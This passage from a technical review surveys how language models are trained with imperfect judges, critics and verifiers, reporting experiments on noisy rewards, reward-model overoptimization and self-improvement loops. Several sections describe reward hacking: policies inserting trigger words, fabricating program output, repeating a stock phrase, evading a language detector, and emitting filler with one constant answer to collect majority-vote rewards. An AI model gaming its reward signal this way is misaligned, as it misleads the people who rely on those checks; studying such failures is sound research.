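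The judge was essential, though. Without it, a policy trained to imitate a single attempt of its own began producing meaningless strings of words and symbols. Its win rate on ordinary openings fell to 2.0%, while its safety score rose to 99.5 because meaningless text is rarely harmful. In theory, training a policy on its own samples doesn't change it on average, but random changes can still accumulate when nothing corrects them.

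The policies that started from random weights had only one attempt per opening and imitated the winner. Their win rates are low because they competed against the original model, which was fully pretrained.

| What the policy imitated | Win rate, ordinary openings | Win rate, unsafe openings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| Rewrites | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Judge's choice of original or rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
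| Judge's choice of attempt or rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

The rewrites made the policy safer but barely improved its writing. When it also learned from its own successful attempts, its win rate on ordinary openings rose from 1.6% to 32.4%. But on unsafe openings, it did better when the judge chose between two texts that the policy had not written. The advantage of a policy's own attempts also depends on the loss. In the runs with earlier pretraining, a policy that imitated whichever the judge preferred, the attempt or the rewrite, won 49.0% of comparisons on ordinary openings, slightly less than one that imitated every rewrite.

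### What the policy overtook

A policy can beat a rewrite without being better than the model that wrote it. Tan and colleagues trained the rewriter to copy safe passages word for word and change only unsafe ones, so on safe passages the policy was compared mostly with ordinary web text. Even the rewrites of unsafe passages shared about 63% of their tokens with the originals. The 8-billion-parameter rewriter might have written something much better if it could have continued the opening freely.

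The improvement can be narrow. In a separate experiment without a rewriter, GPT-OSS-120B judged 16 attempts for quality, and the policy's win rate rose to 86.3%, compared with 66.1% for the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters. The policy had learned to write continuations that the judge preferred, but it averaged only 50.8 on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.1 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B also judged the final test, with the same instructions as in training, so some of the 86.3% may reflect that judge's particular preferences. This objection applies less to the safety experiments, because their training judge was a different model.

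As in Constitutional AI, an ability that the critic's instructions didn't cover could decline. Training for safety and quality lowered the policy's factuality score from 42.3 to 38.0, while ordinary pretraining on the same documents would have lowered it only to 40.8.

### A weak critic for a stronger policy

A critic only has to say something that helps the policy write a better answer, without writing that answer itself as a reviser must. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can do this for a much stronger policy. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments, and the strong model revises its answer. The comment may be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

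They first tried this without any training. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.0% and Qwen3-8B scored 71.7%. With comments from the smaller model, the larger one scored 75.0%. They used a different pair, Phi-4-mini and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, on IFEval and GPQA Diamond. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

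For those two tests, Jin and colleagues also compared good and bad comments. They collected 16 attempts at each question, each with its own comment, then reused one comment for all 16. The "best" comment had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent, where "any of 16" means that at least one of the 16 final answers was right.

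| Condition | IFEval, one answer | IFEval, any of 16 | GPQA, one answer | GPQA, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 61.6 | 77.8 | 50.5 | 83.8 |
| New comment for each answer | 72.1 | 90.8 | 52.0 | 90.4 |
| Best comment reused | – | 90.9 | – | 92.4 |
| Random comment reused | – | 88.5 | – | 87.4 |
| Worst comment reused | – | 88.0 | – | 83.3 |

The AIME result is the weakest of these. The gain is two problems, from 43 to 45 out of 60. If 15 of the problems were coin tosses for the model, its score would typically vary by about two problems from one run to the next. The two methods also tied when the model had two or four attempts.

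On IFEval the gain is large, but even the worst comments produced about four-fifths of it, raising the share of questions with at least one right answer from 77.8% to 88.0%. Each revised answer takes the strong model two attempts instead of one, but doubling the attempts from eight to 16 without comments added only 2.3 points, so extra sampling does not explain the gain. Rereading a draft alongside the instruction probably explains more, since a model that has exceeded a word limit can notice this whatever the comment says. Bai and colleagues' large models likewise revised about as well without a critique. However, the "worst" comments were not always bad, because many questions had no comment that spoiled a right answer.

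Jin and colleagues also report single-answer scores on IFEval of 73.8% with the best comments and 68.3% with the worst. With one attempt there is only one comment to choose from, so both runs used the same comments, and the 5.5-point difference gives an idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

On GPQA, the quality of the comments seems to matter more, since the worst ones removed the whole benefit. But GPQA questions have four options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The rise from 83.8% to 90.4% may therefore mean only that the revised answers were more varied. The score for a single answer rose by 1.5 points, or about three of the 198 questions.

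Jin and colleagues do not report an experiment in which the strong model revised its answer without any comment from the critic. Such an experiment would separate the effect of the critic's comments from the effect of a second attempt.

### Training on the critic's comments

To make the improvement permanent, Jin and colleagues devised on-policy critique distillation, a form of on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher receives a comment instead of a worked solution.

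1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model comments on each.
2. The strong model revises each answer with the comment in view.
3. A filter keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the comment relevant and useful.
4. A frozen copy of the strong model, acting as the teacher, reads the comment and gives probabilities for each token of the *original* answer. The student learns to match these probabilities without seeing the comment.
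5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

The loss has the same form as in Zhao and colleagues' method, except that it uses the reverse divergence and sums over the positions in each answer instead of averaging. Unlike the policy in Constitutional AI, the student never trains on the revised answer, which is used only to test the comment.

The filter does not check whether the original answer was wrong. With the reviser from the earlier example, which corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a policy at 50% would have correct revised answers for 60% of questions. In three-quarters of those cases the original answer was already right, so the comment corrected nothing. The relevance check may remove some of these comments.

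Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 with comments on 2,500 instructions and tested it on IFEval. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with comments by Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 129 GPQA questions and tested it on another 121. Each accuracy is an average over eight answers per question.

| | Before training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| GPQA, 121 questions | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

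### How much did the weak critic add?

The IFEval gain looks real. Accuracy varied during training but was still 68.7% at the end, so the choice of checkpoint made almost no difference. The result also fits the idea that revision sets a ceiling on what training can achieve. The untrained model had scored 72.1% when it could see comments, so training produced about two-thirds of the improvement that revision did. The comparison is rough because the researchers fine-tuned the critic before using it in training.

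The GPQA gain is much less certain. Jin and colleagues chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 121 questions they used to measure the gain, so the reported figure is inflated. With eight answers per question, random variation in the answers alone gives each score a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The final gain of 1.0 points is well within that range. All ten checkpoints scored above the starting point, by an average of 2.3 points, so there may be a small real effect. But all ten are compared with the same starting score, and if that score was low by chance, all ten gains are overstated.

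Jin and colleagues also report that the share of GPQA questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 70.3% to 76.9%. Random guessing would score 90% on this measure. The peak came at the last checkpoint, when average accuracy had fallen back to 39.3%, so no single model achieved both headline figures. The training loss rose from 4.1 to 16.1 over the ten rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the student steadily learning to match its teacher. On the instruction-following task, the loss fell from 10.0 to about 2.

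A more basic problem is that the filter depends on an outside check of which revised answers are correct. Jin and colleagues present their method as suited to tasks where reliable labels are unavailable or too hard for the supervisor to provide, but their experiments don't test that situation. Without that check to screen the weak model's comments, misleading ones would also be used to train the student, and the comparison of best and worst comments suggests that this could do harm.

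Even with the answers available, it's unclear how much the critic contributed. The same answer key could have supported ordinary reinforcement learning, or a run in which the strong model commented on its own work. Jin and colleagues compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so the gain could have come from the key, the model's second look at its own answers, or the weak critic.

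## Learning from a judge's scores and comparisons

Many tasks have no answer key, so training depends on a judge that makes mistakes. A teacher's wrong answer becomes the policy's target, whereas a judge's wrong verdict makes one of the policy's own answers slightly too likely or too unlikely, and correct verdicts on other attempts can outweigh it. The judge only has to give higher scores, on average, to the better of the answers the policy writes, even if it can't reliably recognise a good answer.

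### Youden's index and the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how good the judge has to be when it is a verifier. A verifier can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false negative rate, FN, is the share of right answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FP − FN

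A verifier's J is its acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative J.

Take a single question and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. The training method is GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same question. An attempt's advantage is (r − q)/σ, where r is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, q is the average acceptance rate, and σ is the standard deviation of r. The average advantage is (1 − FN − q)/σ for a right answer and (FP − q)/σ for a wrong one. The difference between them is

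(1 − FN − FP)/σ = J/σ

Now let a single number z control the policy, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The training rule multiplies each attempt's advantage by the derivative of its log-probability with respect to z, which is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Averaged over both kinds of answer, this changes z at a rate proportional to −p(1 − p) · J/σ. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

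dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and t counts training steps. As long as p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.3. On an equal mix of right and wrong answers, the verifier is correct 65% of the time. If the policy is right half the time, right answers have an average advantage of +0.30 and wrong ones −0.30. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the verifier is correct on about 69% of its answers, but the average advantages are +0.06 and −0.57, so the share of wrong answers keeps falling. The policy can therefore approach 100% accuracy even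 though the verifier is never correct more than about 70% of the time.

The noise does slow training. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as long as with a perfect verifier. That is roughly right at medium accuracy, but their equation implies a larger slowdown later on. With the verifier in the example, cutting the error from 50% to 10% takes about four times as long as with a perfect one, and from 10% to 1% about ten times as long.

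Even when J is positive, p doesn't always fall to zero. It stays at 1 if the policy never gets the question right. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, it settles between zero and its starting value.

### Experiments with random errors

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit tests' verdicts. Each figure is an average over five runs.

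| J | FP | FN | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changed where the model predicted it would. But all runs lasted 1,410 steps, so they do not show that the noisier runs would eventually have caught up.

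Of the two verifiers with J = 0.3, the one that accepted wrong answers did worse. Rad and colleagues connect this with how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formula for that stage favours this same verifier, which had no false negatives. The main equation explains the result better. The policy started with few right answers, so the verifier that never accepted a wrong one accepted very few answers, which made σ small. At a success rate of 12.8%, its J/σ is about 2.3 times the other verifier's. With only eight attempts per question, as in the experiment, its advantage shrinks to about 25%.

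Other experiments fit the model less neatly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though J was still 0.4. Qwen models can also improve with random rewards, which doesn't fit either, since J is then zero. In one study, the gain was 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test questions in pretraining.

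### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Rad's model assumes that every wrong answer to a question is equally likely to be accepted. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifiers whose errors depend on some feature of the answer. Their task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a perfect verifier raised the success rate from about 20% to about 90%.

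In one set of experiments, the verifier also accepted any answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy ended at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier. The policy began its answers with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly, but when the word was "python", it wrote something like a program and made up the output.

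These verifiers accept every right answer, so FN is zero and J cannot be negative. Rad's model therefore predicts that the policy will improve or, at worst, stall. That prediction is wrong here because the model treats all wrong answers alike.

Suppose a policy reasons in words in 90% of its attempts and is right in 40% of those. In the other 10% it writes code and is right in only 5% of those. The verifier accepts all the code and marks everything else correctly. J is 0.85, which looks excellent. But code earns a reward every time and words only 40% of the time, so training favours code. If the policy ends up writing only code before its reasoning in words improves, accuracy falls from 36.5% to 5%. By then the verifier accepts every answer, so J is zero and the rewards can't reverse the change.

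Egashira and colleagues measure whether a trigger belongs to a good or a bad habit by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the trigger would have had under a perfect verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

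The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the policy's final performance. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted answers close to the true value on either side. Accepting close answers on only one side caused fewer errors at the start but led to a worse policy. The one-sided errors appear to have trained the policy to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides still rewarded it for aiming at the right value.

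False negatives did less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. At first, almost no correct answers earned a reward, but Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3-7B got around the rule by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

When a perfect verifier was used in one training step out of ten, policies that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it in half the steps. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so only the perfect one still affected what the policy learned.

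### Reward-model overoptimization

A policy can exploit the errors of a reward model too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model. Then they optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score.

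They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy's weights. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the optimized policy to the original one. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

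Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak score. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak of 0.83 comes at about n = 43. By n = 180,000 the whole gain has disappeared, although the small reward model gives the chosen answers higher scores than ever.

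Larger reward models gave higher peaks. With reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the two reward models' scores, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting its judge. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, though, and warn that the pattern may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

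They attribute α and β to different kinds of error. Suppose the small reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. If training then raises the reward model's score by one point, the true score rises by half a point on average. This noise lowers α, but it can never make the true score fall. The true score can fall only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

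Fresh labels reduce only the second kind of error and leave the loss from noise unchanged. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, updating the reward model k times during reinforcement learning raises the final score by β · d · log k.

Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) use no separate reward model and train the policy to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still overoptimize, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits their curves, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

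Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the best achievable score depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the judges that learned from it had 0.6 to 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, and the judge picked one. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest judge, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, only slightly more than log M (99.0%) but much more than √M (80.3%).

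This growth is very slow. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In the theoretical model, the achievable gain is of order √(min(log M, K)), where K is the KL divergence that the trainers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, the labels contain too little information to justify moving the policy further.

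Aouad and colleagues also added random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels, mostly for pairs of similar quality. The trend persisted, though the data fit it slightly less closely.

### Preferences between two weaker models

A comparison doesn't need a judge if one of the two models usually writes better answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a small model and an even smaller one answer the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. They then used these pairs to train a stronger student with 8 billion parameters using DPO. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, with the teachers' own scores in brackets.

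| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Student |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Stronger models' answers, chosen by GPT-4o | | 63.0 |

In every case the student performed much better than both of its teachers. Training with the best pair of teachers also worked slightly better than training on the student's original preference data, which had relied on models with up to about 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4o as judge.

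Imitating the preferred answers would not have worked. In a pilot experiment with a different 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on weak models' preferred answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers paired with rejected ones raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A simpler experiment shows what the student learns from such pairs. A model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. Training it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1. Preferring three headings over two taught the model to write more headings without teaching it a limit.

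### Why the difference can be informative

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for simple classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and the smaller its angle to the true direction, the more accurate it is. Training on the pairs adds the better teacher's direction to the student's and subtracts the worse teacher's.

Let the truth be (1, 0, 0) and the student (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is right 80% of the time. The better teacher is (0.5, 0, 0.87), with an accuracy of 67%, and the worse one is (0.2, 0, 0.98), with 56%. Adding the better teacher to the student and subtracting the worse one gives (1.1, 0.6, −0.11), which raises the student's accuracy to 84%. If the student had learned to copy the better teacher's labels instead, it would have ended at 67%. The teachers have nearly the same error along the third axis, so the subtraction almost cancels it and leaves mostly the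 better teacher's larger component along the truth.

Now suppose the better teacher is (0.5, 0.87, 0). It is as accurate as before, but it shares the student's error along the second axis, while the worse teacher does not. The same update moves the student to (1.1, 1.47, −0.98), and its accuracy falls to 68%. The better teacher is still more accurate than the worse one, but for this student the difference between them points mainly towards a mistake.

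Geng and colleagues show that such cases are rare in high dimensions, because two unrelated errors are then almost always nearly perpendicular. The proof is less reassuring for language models that learned from similar text, because their errors may well be related.

A model can learn from a pair of answers even when both are wrong. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.26% after training to prefer right answers over wrong ones and 57.09% after training on pairs of wrong answers. Two wrong solutions can still differ in the quality of their reasoning. Even a model trained to prefer wrong answers over right ones scored 56.63%, so the correctness of the final answer can't have contributed much to the training signal.

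Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked how often the larger model's answer is the better one. On reasoning problems, exactly one of the two answers was right in only about a fifth of answer pairs. In those pairs, the larger model gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. All seven teacher pairs in their main experiments still improved the student's average score. With Qwen3-8B as the student, the best teacher pair raised the average on four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2.

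Some differences between the paired models made the student worse. When Sun and colleagues used a pair of search models trained with simulated search results, the student's score on one benchmark fell by 1.3 points. They suspect that different simulators had shaped the two models, so they differed in more than quality. Geng and colleagues found that training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model also made it worse. During that training, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. Both came from models much stronger than the student, so it may have been learning to avoid good answers.

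### Which errors average out

A judge's overall error rate doesn't show whether its errors will harm the policy. Suppose two verifiers each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time. The first makes its errors at random, so J is 0.8 on every question, and the policy can approach 100% accuracy. The second is always right about 90% of questions and always wrong about the other 10%, such as those that involve negative numbers. Its J is also 0.8 overall, but it is −1 on the questions it misjudges, so the policy learns to answer those wrongly and ends at 90% accuracy.

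A policy learns a judge's errors only if it can tell the questions the judge scores wrongly from those it scores correctly. In the experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, those questions had nothing in common, so what the policy learned from the other 60% carried over to them. If the errors are systematic, more training only reinforces them.

A pattern in the critic's errors does more damage when the policy can exploit it on many problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak unit tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed performance on new problems, because the policy could not reuse the loophole from one problem on the next. In another study, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that opened with a stock phrase. The phrase alone was enough to win acceptance, and 94% of the policy's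 outputs became "Thought Process:".

Errors of this kind may be common among real judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If the errors had been random, a judge that was right 65% of the time should have been good enough.

A judge can also become less useful even if it doesn't change. In one reviewed study, a verifier without reference answers graded increasingly strong models, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. At that rate, J cannot be higher than 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every right answer.

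## Repeating the loop: self-judging models and chains of supervisors

A judge that never changes may miss more and more errors as the policy gets better. One remedy is to improve the judge too. When a model scores its own answers, each update to the model also changes the judge. In a chain of supervisors, each trained model labels data for a larger one. In both cases, the model trained in one round supervises the next, so both gains and errors can build up.

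### Judging better than writing

A model can learn from its own judgment only if it has a generation-verification gap. Song and colleagues define the gap for a model f that writes answers and a model g that scores them, which may be the same model. Let w(x, y) be the weight that g's score gives to answer y on question x, for example 1 if g accepts the answer and 0 if not. Reweighting f's answers gives a new distribution f_w, and the gap is the resulting change in J, the average quality of the answers:

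f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y)

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and, as its own judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. Like the noisy verifiers in reinforcement learning, this judge helps because it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

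A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60 = 0.4.

They sampled 128 answers per question from base models with up to 72 billion parameters and had each model judge its own answers. On mathematics problems, when the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. For the weakest models, including Llama-2 7B, nearly all judging methods produced no positive gap, although these models solved some of the problems.

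The gap also depended on the task, as these results for Qwen-2 models show. Accuracy is in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Parameters | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Recognising the right answer to a trivia question takes much the same knowledge as producing it, so a model gains almost nothing by judging its own answers. A completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, even on the 4-by-4 grids used here, but only the largest model could check them well enough to benefit. Filtering nearly tripled its accuracy.

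When one model wrote and another judged, the gap was larger with stronger judges and smaller with stronger writers, whose mistakes were harder to spot. Song and colleagues note that a weak model judging a strong one does not reliably produce a positive gap.

They then repeated the process, fine-tuning each Qwen-1.5 model on the answers it had accepted and having the new model judge again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Part of the first round's gain was superficial, because fine-tuning taught the two smallest models to put their answers in the required format.

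If the judge in the example kept the same acceptance rates, accuracy would rise from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, and approach 100%. Real models stop improving earlier, possibly because they settle on wrong answers to some questions. Song and colleagues found that, over the rounds, a model became more likely to be right at least once in a few attempts but less likely to be right at least once in many. The judge may have been rejecting rare correct answers along with the errors.

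### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains such gains as "sharpening". Training can concentrate probability on answers that the model already rates highly but rarely produces, though it cannot give the model information it lacks. In the paper's main theory, the model's rating of a response is the probability it gives to the whole response.

A model can fail to produce its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose 60% of its responses begin with A and 40% with B. After A, there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with A and produces a 6% response. Sampling several complete responses and comparing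 their probabilities would usually find the 36% one.

Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 responses and keeping the most probable one. This often gave higher accuracy than picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected responses also improved them, so training can make at least part of the benefit permanent. In theory, this can happen because once a response has more than half the total probability, picking the most likely token at each step is certain to produce it.

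The number of samples needed depends on the probability p that the original model produces its best response to a given question. The coverage coefficient is the average of 1/p over questions, which is about 3 if p is always 0.36 and 10,000 if p is always 0.0001. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. A reinforcement learning method that explores unusual responses can sometimes use fewer.

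"Best" here means most probable, and the 36% response may be wrong. Sharpening helps only to the extent that the model's confidence matches correctness, and it has little left to change once nearly all the probability is on one response.

### A predicted plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where the loop will level off. They describe a model by two numbers. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of its ordinary answers. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for answers that the model has selected from several of its own. Lower values are supposed to mean greater ability. With G = U_s − U_v for the gap between them, the model assumes that

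dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

where t counts rounds of training and α, β, k and b are constants to be estimated. The solver learns faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β and the gap closes. It shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the solver ends at

U_s(0) − [α/(α − β)] · [G(0) − b/k]

Suppose U_s starts at 100 and U_v at 70, α is three times β, and b is zero. The solver's uncertainty falls by 45 and the verifier's by 15, so both reach 55 and training stops. The solver ends up better than the verifier was at the start, because the verifier also improved.

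In one set of experiments, Phi-4-mini's score on the questions it trained on rose from 30.3% to 45.1% for competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% for school mathematics. Exponential curves explained over 90% of the variation in the model's uncertainty over ten rounds. This is only modest support for the theory, since most curves that level off look roughly exponential. Uncertainty is also a risky measure of ability, because it falls just as readily when a model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

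The equations predict that a little outside data will raise the plateau, and that the timing will hardly matter. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. This raised scores on competition mathematics by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with self-improvement alone. On school mathematics the changes were +0.1 and −0.8. DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.2% there, and both small models had already reached more than 88% by themselves, so they had little to learn from its answers. Results differed by at most 2.2 points depending on whether the data was added in the first round, in the eighth or evenly throughout.

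### Collapse under majority-vote rewards

Neither theory predicts that the loop will erase its earlier gains, but this can happen when a model's own votes determine its reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 if not.

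This worked well at first. The model's accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets, its peak matched that of reinforcement learning with true answers. The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. The model trained on it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The model also collapsed when trained on one of the easier sets for more than two passes.

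The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. All 32 solutions then agreed, so each earned full reward.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives another example, from Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how much sucrose to add to a solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In a problem about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. The model could still do the scientific reasoning, but training on this reward had led it to ignore the result when giving its final answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting for the same model and two other Qwen models, all trained on the easier MATH problems.

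Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer can let its accuracy stall or make it much worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to a question towards 1, whether or not it is right. By itself, this amounts to sharpening. If a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems and its single attempts are right 45% of the time, accuracy should rise to 60% and stay there. But a model that answers 0 to everything earns the same reward with much lower accuracy. A model learns whichever behavior is easier, and on hard problems a constant answer may be easier than a consistent solution.

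The remedies tried in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* fit this explanation. Training only on the easiest third of the DAPO problems prevented collapse for three full passes, even when the researchers identified the easy problems by how often the model's answers agreed with each other, without using the true answers. Stopping early also worked, but it required known answers for about 1% of the data.

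A third remedy was to collect the original model's majority votes before training and keep them fixed. Giving the same answer to every problem then earns almost no reward, because the stored answers differ. Training was stable and did about as well as with continually updated votes, so in this case letting the judge evolve with the policy added instability and no clear benefit.

Collapse is also less damaging when there are very few problems. When the model was trained directly on the 30 problems of one competition, without their answers, its solutions to nearly every problem came to agree on a single answer, yet its accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that the solutions to each problem agreed before the model could learn to give the same answer to every problem. Once all 32 solutions to a problem agree, their rewards are equal and the updates stop.

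### Refreshing the teacher every round

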